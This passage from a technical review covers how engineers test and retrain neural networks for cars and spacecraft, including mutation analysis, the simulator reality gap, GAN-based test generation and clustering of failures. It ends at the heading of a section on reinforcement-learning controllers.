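Engineers also need to know whether their existing tests would detect a fault, which good requirements and fast searches do not show. For ordinary code, they can use mutation analysis, which TEASMA adapts to neural networks. They create mutants, which are copies of the program with one small fault planted in each. The mutation score for such code is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

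Space companies had not adopted the method, according to the University of Luxembourg's page on its FAQAS and FAQAS2 projects, *Fault-based, Automated Quality Assurance Assessment and Augmentation for Space Software*. The university ran the projects with GomSpace Luxembourg, LuxSpace, the Finnish company Huld and ESA, which initiated the work. The main obstacle was computing time, because tests of space software often need simulators or special hardware. If a set of tests takes 10 minutes, running it on 4,000 faulty copies of the software takes four weeks. SnT's *Improving Safety Amongst The Stars* describes the plan to run the tests on a representative subset of the copies. In principle, a random sample of about 400 copies is enough to estimate the score to within five percentage points.

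*Fuzzing for CPS Mutation Testing* (2023) reports on software from satellites now in orbit. The tests for a mathematical library for flight software had the highest mutation score. They meet a demanding coverage standard, MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. They still missed 3,891 faults planted in the library.

For example, suppose the code contains "if x < 10" and the planted fault changes it to "if x ≤ 10". Tests with x = 5 and x = 15 meet the standard, because the condition is true once and false once. But they miss the fault, because the two versions behave differently only when x = 10.

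The tool MOTIF searches for such inputs by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of inputs and checking whether the original and the faulty copy give different outputs on any of them. *MOTIF* (2024) reports that the tool detected an average of 1,399 of the 3,891 escaped faults (36%). In a utility library from an industrial partner, it detected 120 of 290 (41%). Many of the faults in these libraries show up only for a very small range of inputs.

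Each of these detections reveals a gap in the flight software's tests, which did not include the input that exposed the fault. That input can become a new test once engineers confirm that the original program's output for it is correct. The gaps do not mean that the flying software contains such faults, and some of the differences in output may be too small to affect a mission.

The faults that MOTIF did not detect are harder to interpret. Some may need a rarer input. Others may be equivalent mutants, which no test could detect because their changes never affect the program's behaviour. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) reports an independent study of the fault-handling software of Eu:CROPIS, a German satellite. Researchers inspected 96 mutants by hand and found that 23 still met the specification. After they removed these and 11 others that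 broke the method's assumptions, the mutation score was about 81%.

Equivalent mutants make it hard to set a pass mark. Published mutation scores for cyber-physical systems software range from 55% to 95%, and the University of Luxembourg notes that there are no clear guidelines for an acceptable score. A score of 80% could mean that the tests miss a fifth of real faults, or that they miss almost none and most surviving mutants are equivalent.

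## Whether simulated test results hold in the real world

Most of the failures described so far happened in a simulator, where a car may behave differently than it would on a real road. Researchers call this difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap and describes two ways it misleads testers. False alarms are failures that happen only in the simulator, such as hitting a pedestrian the car would have stopped for on a real road, and engineers waste time on them. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than reality, so the tests miss real failures.

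### Where the gap comes from

A simulator can be accurate in some respects and wrong in others. Most visibly, simulated cars, people and road markings look different from real ones, and a network trained on photographs may misread them.

Other differences come from the sensors. A real camera adds noise and lens distortion, and spray from a wet road can disturb a lidar. Simulators often omit or approximate these effects. The physics may be wrong too, for example if the simulated car turns more tightly or brakes harder than the real one.

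The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. A simulated pedestrian on a fixed path keeps walking in front of the car, but a real one may see the car and jump back. This would make the simulator produce too many crashes. The simulator could also miss crashes, because a real pedestrian may do something that nobody programmed into it, such as turning round halfway across the road.

A single test can combine real and simulated parts. For example, a real car can drive among simulated traffic, or a car's real computer can process simulated images. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify each experiment by whether each of six components was real or simulated. These components include the road scenario, the other road users, the sensing and the car's motion.

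### Testing one small car in four ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which of these differences change test results. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, built a simulated copy of it, and ran matching tests in four ways:

- In pure simulation, both the sensor data and the car's movements are simulated.
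- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves around a room, but its software receives simulated sensor data. Tracking cameras measure the car's position and the simulator copies it.
- In mixed-reality testing, the real car's software receives real sensor data with simulated objects added.
- In real-world testing, everything is real.

They tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that drives from camera images, trained on data from 50 real laps of a track in the first room. The other had no learned perception. It used a fixed rule to group nearby points from the depth sensor into obstacles, then planned a path around them.

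Each scenario had two stationary obstacles. In the easy scenario, both stood on straight sections. In the hard scenario, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. A third scenario used a different track in a new room, with an unfamiliar background and narrower lane markings. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and scenario | Real world | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
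|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

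Pure simulation made the same camera network look worse than it was in the hard scenario, where it produced only false alarms, and better than it was in the new room. A tester therefore could not have corrected the results by assuming that the simulator always erred in the same direction.

The network was trained on real images, so the simulated ones were unlike its training data, which probably explains the false alarms. In the new room, the real surroundings were unlike the training data instead. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid this difference.

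They also traced the depth-sensor system's failures to perception. When they gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The failures had not shown up in simulation because the simulated depth data was cleaner than the real sensor's.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. The real car's left turns had an average radius of 1.79 m, and the simulated car's were 0.81 m tighter. For right turns, the difference was only 0.16 m. The researchers suspect that the real car steers unevenly and that the simulator was calibrated on right turns.

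Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed these steering errors, but this was almost guaranteed because the real car makes the turn and the simulator copies its position. In the hard scenario, the camera network still failed all five runs with the real car's physics and simulated images, so better physics alone did not correct the result.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few runs. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference as large as 5 failures in 5 runs against 0 in 5 would have a probability of about 0.8% by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. For 4 in 8 against 0 in 8, the probability would be about 8%. The car failed in 4 of 8 runs in both mixed reality and the real world, but each result is compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%. The collisions happened at the same place in both, which is further evidence that they agree, although the car left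 its lane at slightly different points.

The obstacles never moved, so the experiment provides no evidence about the behaviour of other road users. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that the car was small, the tracks were simple and the simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger than it would be with industrial equipment.

Mixed-reality tests need a real car and run in real time, so nobody can use them to search thousands of scenarios. The researchers suggest replaying failures from pure simulation on the real car. This would expose the false alarms but miss failures like those of the depth-sensor system, which never failed in pure simulation and so would have left nothing to replay. A tester should therefore also replay a random sample of the scenarios that passed.

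### Simulators that disagree

A simulator can also give different results for two runs of the same scenario. Testers call a test flaky when this happens. The cause may be deliberate, such as CARLA's randomly moving pedestrians, or small variations in timing. Amini, Naseri and Nejati have studied flaky tests in driving simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues do not count flakiness as part of the reality gap, because it is a difference between two simulations, but it makes the gap harder to measure.

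If a scenario ends in a crash in 20% of runs, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it pass. The tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Repeating every scenario 14 times would use most of the simulation runs available to a search, so it makes more sense to repeat only the scenarios that look dangerous or borderline.

Flakiness also distorts the search. An algorithm that keeps the most dangerous of 1,000 results will tend to keep scenarios that happened to go badly on that run, and some of these will be harmless when the tester repeats them. The algorithm may also discard more dangerous scenarios that happened to go well.

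One possible remedy is to use a second simulator. A crash that happens in two independently built simulators is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, so a result from one simulator is not enough to rule out such a quirk.

However, counting only shared failures can discard too much. With the fast and slow simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared, it would have removed more than nine in ten of the reported failures. That pair was unusual because one simulator was deliberately simplified. Two detailed simulators may agree more often, but they can also share an error. If both supply perfect depth data, both will miss the failures that the small car had in the real world. Scenarios on which simulators disagree are therefore best tested in the real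 world rather than dismissed.

### What most studies leave unmeasured

Of the 235 studies in the review, 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and the real world, mainly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Almost all (94%) report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies, about a quarter, report more than one kind of measure, such as both the similarity of sensor data and the system's driving behaviour.

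A more realistic image does not necessarily make the test result more accurate. In the small-car experiment, both improved. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images, rose from 0.21 for simulated images of obstacles to 0.93 for mixed-reality ones, and the camera network's failures then matched the real ones. A study that measured only image similarity could not have shown that the failures matched. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even the 61 studies with several kinds of measure do not establish which differences change a test's outcome.

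The review covers peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards in the Scopus database. Car makers can compare their simulators with their own test drives, but the review's figures don't include any of these results that they keep private.

### Testing a spacecraft's eyes on the ground

Car makers can test a real car on a real road, but a team building vision-based navigation for a spacecraft usually has to test it before anyone can take pictures from the planned orbit. *Validation Methodologies for AI-Based Vision Systems for Autonomous Navigation in Space* (Rebsamen, Höfflin and Wassner, 2026), presented at ESA's Clean Space Days in July 2026, compares three ways of supplying test images.

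The cheapest way to make test images is to render them on a computer. Rendering can produce large numbers of images and update the view as the simulated spacecraft moves, but the lighting is often not realistic enough, and testers have to add camera effects afterwards.

The second approach is to build a physical model of the target, such as a satellite, and have robots move it in front of a real camera. ESA's GRALS is one such facility. The light, reflections and camera effects are real, but the robots and mounts can appear in the picture, and the room limits how far away the target can be. The camera that Rebsamen and colleagues are developing should work at more than 100 m.

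Their own testbed, VSTB, takes a third approach. It shows rendered images on a screen and points the real camera at it, so the images pass through a real lens and sensor before the network processes them. They rated the three methods as follows, from − (poor) to ++ (very good):

| Property | Robot-moved model | Camera and screen | Rendering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic camera effects | ++ | + | − |
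| No unwanted objects in the picture | − | ++ | ++ |
| Closed-loop tests without later image editing | − | ++ | ++ |
| Repeatable results | + | + | ++ |
| No physical model needed | − | + | + |
| No textured computer model needed | + | − | − |
| Low cost and quick changes | − | + | ++ |

The screen testbed's own developers made these judgements, and they planned to check the testbed against GRALS data next. The table also omits lighting, the physical model's other main strength. A screen cannot correct a reflection that the computer rendered wrongly, and an ordinary screen cannot reproduce the contrast between direct sunlight and black space. A team could therefore train and search on rendered images, use the screen to check the effect of its camera, and save the robots for a few final tests.

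Rebsamen and colleagues distinguish technical differences between images from differences that worsen the network's estimates of position and orientation. They report that camera effects too small for a person to see can affect the network's performance. A large difference in the background might have no effect. Testers should therefore compare the network's errors on matched images from two sources, as well as how similar the images look.

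According to a 2026 report on ESA's Φsat-2, a small satellite that runs neural networks on board to analyse pictures of the Earth, the mission's first images from orbit differed markedly from the simulated ones. Analysing these images is a payload task, separate from controlling the satellite, so an error would not turn the satellite the wrong way. The mismatch is still a warning for developers of navigation cameras, who also depend on simulated images, but it does not show how well a navigation network would perform under similar conditions.

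### Turning simulated views into realistic images

A generative network can also make a simulator's images more realistic. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) combined such a network with a search for failures. They tested their method, DESIGNATE, on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and on the ESA project's network that does the same for Mars images.

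DESIGNATE repeats five steps:

1. A search algorithm chooses a position and direction for the camera.
2. The simulator produces a label map of that view, in which the colour of each pixel gives its class, such as sand or bedrock.
3. A generative network turns the label map into a realistic image.
4. The network under test labels the realistic image, and DESIGNATE compares the answer with the label map.
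5. The search algorithm uses the scores to choose new camera positions.

The third step uses Pix2PixHD, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network generates images and a second is trained to tell them apart from real photographs, which pushes the first to produce more convincing images. Attaoui and colleagues trained Pix2PixHD on the same photographs and label maps that developers had used to train the network under test.

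One of the search's two objectives is to make the network's answer as inaccurate as possible. The researchers measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the network's answer and the correct one. They used the IoU for cars in street scenes and the mean IoU over all classes in Mars images.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 80 showing sand and 20 showing rock, and the network labels all of them sand. The IoU for sand is 80/100 = 0.8, and for rock it is 0/20 = 0. The mean is 0.4, although 80% of the pixels are correct. The mean IoU thus gives a small but dangerous rock the same weight as the large area of sand around it.

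The other objective is to find images unlike those the search has already saved. Comparing pixels would not work well, because turning the camera slightly shifts every pixel while the scene stays the same. DESIGNATE therefore uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of features, and measures the distance d to the closest saved image. The score, which the search tries to minimise, is:

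similarity = 1 / (1 + d)

A distance of 0 gives a score of 1, and a distance of 19 gives 0.05. If d is below a set threshold, the image gets a score of 2, worse than any other. The image can then only replace its closest saved neighbour, and only if the network does worse on the new image than on that neighbour. NSGA-II runs this search for 100 generations of 12 images each.

On Mars, the network performed worst on the plain simulator images that the same search found without the GAN. Its median mean IoU was 0.32 on those images, compared with 0.49 on DESIGNATE's images and 0.64 on randomly chosen realistic ones. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the low score to the simulator's unrealistic images. If they are right, many of the failures are false alarms.

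Retraining supports their explanation. In Pastore and Attaoui (2024), in *TIA*, a talk at an ESA workshop, the median before retraining was 0.47. It rose to 0.56 after retraining with DESIGNATE's images, but was 0.46 when the researchers left out the GAN. The paper reports somewhat different figures, measured on 966 real Mars images:

| Retraining data | Median in the talk | Median in the paper |
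|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Original images only | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Original and random realistic images | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Original and plain simulator images | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Original and DESIGNATE images | 0.56 | 0.53 |

DESIGNATE improved the median by 0.09 in both versions. Longer training on the original images accounts for 0.02 to 0.03 of that, which leaves a worthwhile gain of 0.06 to 0.07. Random realistic images helped less than DESIGNATE's, so both the search and the GAN contributed.

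The median also does not show that the highest scores fell after retraining. In the paper, the best quarter of images scored at least 0.77 before retraining and at least 0.69 after. Training longer on only the original images lowered this threshold further, to 0.63, so the generated images probably did not cause the drop. Retraining mainly helped with the worst images. The score that 95% of images exceeded rose from 0.01 to 0.19, while the average rose by only 0.04.

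For street scenes, DESIGNATE's images raised the median IoU for cars on real photographs from 0.82 to 0.90. Plain simulator images also helped there, raising it to 0.86. The street simulator was more realistic than the Mars one, so a GAN may matter most for teams that lack a good simulator, as is common in space projects.

DESIGNATE narrows only the difference in appearance between simulated and real images. It tests single images, so its results don't cover braking, steering or moving traffic. Its GAN was trained on the same photographs as the network under test. It can show familiar kinds of sand and rock in new arrangements, but it has no examples of a Martian dust storm unless those photographs include one.

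### Whether the labels still fit the picture

DESIGNATE's scores are valid only if the realistic image matches the label map. If the map contains a car but the GAN leaves it out, a network that correctly finds no car gets an IoU of 0, and the tester would wrongly record a serious failure.

A GAN that makes simulated images more realistic can also remove objects from them. Attaoui and colleagues added their GAN to DeepJanus, another search method, which often placed cars far from the camera. Many of these cars disappeared from the realistic images because the GAN's training photographs contained no cars that covered only a few pixels. The researchers argue that such distant cars matter little for driving. The same kind of error could matter more on Mars, where a small patch of pixels may be a rock in the rover's path.

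They found a clearer case in TACTIC, an existing method that changes the weather in real photographs. The network's median IoU for cars fell to 10% on TACTIC's rain and daytime-snow images. The altered images contained no visible cars, but a tester relying on the score might have concluded that the network fails in bad weather.

DESIGNATE looks for such errors in street scenes by comparing the network's IoU on the plain simulator image with its IoU on the realistic version. The network usually does better on the realistic version because it was trained on photographs. If its IoU there is lower by more than 0.1, DESIGNATE discards the image. The researchers chose this limit after inspecting examples from 1,000 random image pairs.

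Suppose the network scores 0.75 on the simulator image and 0 on the realistic one. The GAN may have removed the car, in which case DESIGNATE should discard the image. But the car may still be clearly visible and the network may have missed it. DESIGNATE would then discard the kind of failure that realistic images should reveal.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the network misses the car in the simulator image and the GAN then removes it, both scores are 0 and the image passes the filter. At least a quarter of DESIGNATE's saved street images had an IoU of 0 for cars. Under the filter's rule, each of these must also have scored 0.1 or less on the simulator image. The scores alone cannot show how many are real failures and how many are missing cars that the GAN removed.

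The researchers used no such filter for Mars because they had seen no generated images that looked less realistic than the simulator's. But a realistic-looking image can still lack a rock that is on the label map.

Attaoui and colleagues cite the retraining results as evidence that the filter works, since training on bad images should not have improved the network's performance on real ones. The improvement shows that the labels were good enough on average for training, but some reported failures could still be false, because networks can learn from data with some wrong labels. A more direct check would be to have people label a random sample of the lowest-scoring images without seeing the label maps, and count how often their labels differ from the maps.

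### Searching without a label map

DESIGNATE also needs a simulator that can produce label maps. Two well-known space simulators, PANGU and SurRender, cannot produce them for the rocks, sand and soil that a rover has to recognise. PANGU is widely used in the space industry, including by ESA, and can simulate planetary surfaces, cameras and radiation noise. Adding the missing labels would require extra simulation models, which a small company may not be able to afford.

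Attaoui and Pastore developed ORBIT, the method behind their flipping experiment, for this situation. Like DESIGNATE, it searches for varied images, but instead of comparing outputs with the label map, it uses one of their four substitutes: consistency under flipping, resistance to noise, surprise adequacy or uncertainty. To estimate uncertainty, ORBIT runs the network five times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary.

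The network's median mean IoU was 0.44 with flipping, the most effective of the four. Noise gave 0.48 and surprise 0.50, similar to the 0.50 that the search reached with label maps. Uncertainty was barely more effective than random images, at 0.63 compared with 0.64. If the network's two answers are inconsistent under flipping, at least one must be wrong, but an uncertain answer may still be correct.

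In these comparisons, the researchers still used label maps to generate the realistic images, so that only the search signal changed. They then replaced Pix2PixHD with CycleGAN, which turns a simulator's image directly into a realistic one. It learns from simulated images and real photographs, without needing matching pairs. The search covered almost the same kinds of scene with either GAN, though not always equally often.

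CycleGAN gives a weaker guarantee that a rock in the simulator will appear in the final image. But ORBIT's search depends less on that guarantee, because it compares the network's answers for a generated picture and a flipped or noisy copy of it. If a rock disappears, it is missing from both versions, so failing to find it does not worsen the network's score. The search may still waste time on camera positions chosen to show that rock.

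The images that ORBIT finds have no labels, so people must label them before engineers can use them for retraining. This takes time, but it avoids DESIGNATE's central assumption because people label what the picture shows. Retraining on these images, with flipping and CycleGAN, raised the median score on real Mars images from 0.44 to 0.51, compared with 0.53 for DESIGNATE. Retraining on random realistic images from Pix2PixHD gave a median of 0.49, so ORBIT's search added little to the median. The search helped more with the worst cases, as 95% of images scored above 0.21 with ORBIT, compared with 0.11 with random images.

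## Grouping failures by cause and retraining the network

Tests and searches can turn up thousands of images that a network gets wrong. IEE, for example, was developing a system that uses a camera on the instrument panel to tell where the driver is looking. One of its networks sorts images of an eye into eight gaze directions. It got 95.95% of 132,630 simulated test images right and misclassified the other 5,371.

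For a safety analysis, engineers need to know under which conditions the network fails, how often those conditions occur and what harm can follow. Suppose the network misjudges the driver's gaze when the head is turned more than 60° and a shadow covers part of the face. If drivers turn their heads that far 1% of the time, and a shadow covers part of the face for 10% of that time, the two conditions coincide for 3.6 seconds per hour of driving. Engineers can then judge whether a missed warning in those seconds could lead to a crash, and whether a second camera would help.

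*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) calls such a condition a hazard-triggering event. Engineers usually look for these events by inspecting the failing images one by one, which is slow and makes rare causes easy to overlook.

### Clustering by heatmap

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a method called HUDD that sorts the failing images into clusters. They expected images that fail for the same reason to make the network rely on the same neurons. The analysis has five steps:

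1. For each failing image, compute how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. The scores for one layer form a heatmap.
2. Rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and compute the distance between every two heatmaps.
3. Start with each image as its own cluster, and repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds the least variation.
4. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them more uniform. Do this for every layer and keep the layer with the most uniform clusters.
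5. Look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

The first step works backwards from the network's output. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_k (c_ik / Σ_j c_jk) · R_k

Here R_k is the relevance of neuron k in the layer above, and c_ik is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to k. Fahmy and colleagues count only positive weights in their version for simple layers. Suppose neuron k has a relevance of 1, and two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 feed it through weights of 0.6 and 0.3. Their contributions are 1.2 and 0.3, so they receive relevances of 0.8 and 0.2.

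The second step uses straight-line distance. If a layer had only two neurons, three images might have the heatmaps (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The first two are 0.1 apart and would probably end up in the same cluster, while the third is 1.13 from the first. A real heatmap can have more than 43,000 entries, and the 5,371 gaze failures form about 14.4 million pairs.

HUDD sorted the gaze failures into 16 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each cluster sees 80 images, or 1.5% of the failures.

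### What the gaze failures had in common

Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022), in *HUDD*, point out that different causes call for different remedies. The gaze clusters included these:

| What the images show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gaze is close to the border between two directions | Too few such images in training | Retrain, or add a camera at another angle |
| The eye is closed | The network has no class for closed eyes | Add an output class |
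| The eye looks at the centre | The eight directions do not include the centre | Add an output class |
| The eye is in an unlikely position and the pupil barely visible | The simulator produces unrealistic images | Improve the simulator |

Retraining is useful only for the borderline cases. More pictures of closed eyes would not help, because the network must output one of eight gaze directions, none of which fits a closed eye.

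To check the clusters objectively, Fahmy and colleagues used the simulator's settings for each image, such as the angle of the head. They listed values of these settings at which they expected errors, such as the borders between gaze directions. They counted a cluster as explained if one of the listed settings varied at least 50% less within the cluster than among all the failures, and the setting's average in the cluster was close to one of the listed values. Of the clusters they assessed, 13 of 15 met both conditions for the gaze network, 15 of 17 for a network that classifies head position, and 8 of 14 for one that detects closed eyes.

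The faces in both unexplained head-position clusters showed white teeth, which stood out in the grey images and did not appear in the training images. Visible teeth were not on the list. Finding unexpected causes like this one is a good reason to use clustering, but a check against a list of expected causes does not count them.

### Clustering without access to the network

HUDD needs the activations and weights inside the network, which a supplier may not provide. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces SAFE, which needs only the failing images. VGG-16, the image network used earlier to estimate fault counts, turns each image into 512 features, and principal component analysis compresses these to 256. The DBSCAN algorithm then finds dense regions using two settings, a distance and a minimum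 number of images. An image with at least that many others within the distance is a core point, and core points close to one another form a cluster. DBSCAN treats images with no core point nearby as noise.

SAFE groups images that look alike, whether or not the network relied on the features they share. HUDD's heatmaps should in principle separate causes better, but SAFE's clusters covered more of the values at which the researchers expected errors. SAFE covered 92% of these values for gaze and 80% for head position, compared with 71% and 60% for HUDD. These results do not support the earlier conclusion by Fahmy and colleagues that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error.

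SAFE also needs much less time and memory to run. For the gaze network's new images, extracting features took about three minutes and 74 MB of memory, while computing heatmaps took 65 minutes and about 79 GB.

Engineers can replace each part of these methods, for example by using another feature extractor or clustering algorithm. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) evaluates 99 such combinations. In a later project for ESA, Pastore and Attaoui kept VGG-16 and DBSCAN but compressed the features with UMAP, a method that can preserve curved patterns in the data. SAFE had used principal component analysis for this step because, in tests, it was much faster than UMAP and gave clusters of similar quality.

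### Causes that clustering can miss

Failures with a rare cause may not form their own cluster. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of ten images showing an eye in an unusual position. DBSCAN groups these images into a cluster if its minimum number of points is ten or lower. Otherwise, it discards most of them as noise or adds them to a similar cluster. HUDD discards no images, so it may merge a few unusual ones into a larger cluster.

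An engineer who looks at only five randomly chosen images from a large cluster has a 77% chance of missing a cause that accounts for 5% of the cluster. This risk matters most when there are few clusters. On a network that detects whether a person wears glasses, SAFE typically sorted about 820 misclassified photographs into only two clusters, while HUDD found 14 in a similar set. Real photographs have no simulator settings, so the researchers could not check whether each of SAFE's two clusters had a single cause.

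Clustering also cannot reveal a cause that all the failures share. The head-position network got 94% of its training images right but only 44% of its test images. Fahmy and colleagues attribute the difference to the faces, because the training images showed six simulated faces and the test images showed a seventh. Every failing test image therefore showed the same unfamiliar face, so the face could not distinguish one cluster from another. Comparing the failing images with the test images the network got right would not have revealed the cause either, because those showed the same face. Engineers would have had to compare the test images with the training images.

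### Turning a cluster into a readable condition

Someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to choose the right description from a list. They were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that more images helped. The test was easier than the real task, because an engineer has no list of answers to choose from.

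SEDE, the method in the 2022 paper on hazard-triggering events, produces the description automatically. It starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs, for which nobody has recorded the exact angle of the head or the light. SEDE therefore uses a simulator to generate similar images with known settings. It runs three genetic searches for each cluster:

1. Find varied simulated images whose heatmaps fall within the cluster.
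2. For each of these, find a similar image that the network gets wrong.
3. For each wrong one, find a similar image that the network gets right.

A rule-learning algorithm called PART then compares the settings of the wrong and right images. Fahmy and colleagues give an example of its output, to be read from the top until a rule applies:

1. The head is turned right by more than 50.34°: wrong.
2. The head is turned right by less than 13.34°, or faces straight ahead or left: right.
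3. The head is tilted by more than 60° and turned right by more than 30°: wrong.
4. The head is tilted by 60° or less: right.
5. Anything else: wrong.

Together, the rules mean that the network fails when the head is turned right by more than 50.34°, or by at least 13.34° while tilted more than 60°. Engineers can estimate how often drivers hold their heads in these positions. Decision trees gave similar rules for the braking scenarios, but those scenarios came from a simulator.

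PART's rules leave out any setting shared by the images the network gets wrong and those it gets right. For example, if people look up in both groups, the rules will not include that, even though the network may fail only when people look up. SEDE therefore adds the range of each omitted setting among the images the network gets wrong.

In the regions that SEDE's rules described, the networks' accuracy dropped by up to 80%. However, SEDE can only describe conditions that its simulator can produce. For a network that locates points on a face, SEDE generated no images for one of the ten clusters. The three searches also took an average of 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

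Vision-language models, which take images and produce text, could draft descriptions of each group of failures without a simulator. A model may describe an accidental similarity, such as blue eyes, as readily as a real cause. Engineers could check each description on images the model has not seen, by comparing how often the network fails with and without the described feature. Even an accurate description such as "head turned far to the side" would lack the exact angle that SEDE provides.

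### Accuracy after retraining

HUDD also uses its clusters to choose new training images. It compares a large pool of unlabelled images with the known failures and assigns the closest matches to each cluster. In the experiments, it chose about 30% as many images as there were failures and divided them among the clusters in proportion to their size. A cluster with a tenth of the 5,371 gaze failures would get about 161 new images. After people label the images, HUDD duplicates some of them until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes count as much as common ones. It then continues training the existing network on these images and the original training data.

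SAFE instead picks the new images closest to each cluster's core points. The table gives the accuracy on the test set before and after retraining. For the comparison with random images, the researchers labelled as many images as for HUDD.

| Network's task | Before | Random new images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
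| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Points on a face | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD's largest gain was 30 percentage points and SAFE's was 34, both on the network that locates points on a face. But retraining on randomly chosen images gained 29 percentage points on the same network, probably because the new images included two more faces. Across the six networks, choosing images by cluster added 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points over random choice with HUDD, and 0.5 to 5.3 with SAFE. SAFE's largest lead is partly due to using more new images for that network, 659 compared with 502 for the other methods.

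Even these smaller gains may be overstated. HUDD and SAFE chose new images that resembled failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set, which gave both methods an advantage over random selection. SAFE leaves out images that resemble no known failure because its developers assume that the test set represents real use. A fairer comparison would use a second test set that played no part in the selection.

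SEDE can generate labelled training images from its rules. Retraining networks on these images raised their accuracy by up to 18 points. The researchers tested the two head-position networks on 500 photographs of one person, so it is unclear how much those networks would improve for other drivers.

### New failures after retraining

Retraining changes weights that the network also uses for images it already gets right. Adding random images to the training data made the gaze network slightly worse overall, even though the data still included all the original images.

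A higher overall accuracy can also hide new failures. HUDD's gain of 0.28 percentage points for gaze means that the retrained network classified about 370 more test images correctly than the original. It may have corrected 370 errors and introduced none, or corrected 1,370 and introduced 1,000. If many of the new errors were on images of drivers looking down at a phone, the retrained network could be more dangerous than the original. Fahmy and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which cannot distinguish these cases.

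Testers can find new failures by running the old and new networks on the same images and listing those that only the old one got right. They can cluster these images too. If one condition accounts for most of them, the engineers can add more training images of that condition or keep the old network.

### ESA's Test, Improve, Assure project

ESA's *TIA (Test, Improve, Assure)* (2022) outlines a project to apply these methods to space systems, with a budget of €90,000 over 24 months. TIA has three phases:

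1. Test the network on real data and cluster the failures to find their causes.
2. Generate new inputs that belong to each cluster, using a simulator or a generative network, and retrain on them.
3. Use clustering to identify which kinds of input the tests have already covered, and generate test inputs far from these.

The third phase searches for causes of failure that were absent from the original test set, which SAFE's selection does not account for. Engineers repeat the second and third phases until the network's performance stops changing. ESA argues that more sampling should then reveal no further unsafe areas, provided the earlier sampling covered the inputs efficiently. But performance could also level off because the simulator cannot produce the remaining failures, so this stopping rule cannot provide the "safety guarantees" mentioned in the project's full title.

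The project's second-phase work includes DESIGNATE, which makes simulated Mars images more realistic. For the first phase, Pastore and Attaoui analysed a network that detects solar ejections, clouds of charged particles that the Sun throws out. They subtracted one input image from another before extracting features, so that the clusters would reflect the changes between them. They then divided each difference image by its most common pixel value to put the images on a similar scale.

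They interpreted one cluster of failures as "too much noise" and another as "no ejection". Their slides give no counts or accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many failures each cause explains. Engineers could address the first cause by filtering the noise or having the system reject images that are too noisy. The second description is less helpful because it could mean that the network raised false alarms, that the images were wrongly labelled as containing an ejection, or that they contained one too faint to see. Engineers would have to compare the images with their labels before deciding whether to retrain the network or correct the data.

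## Testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning

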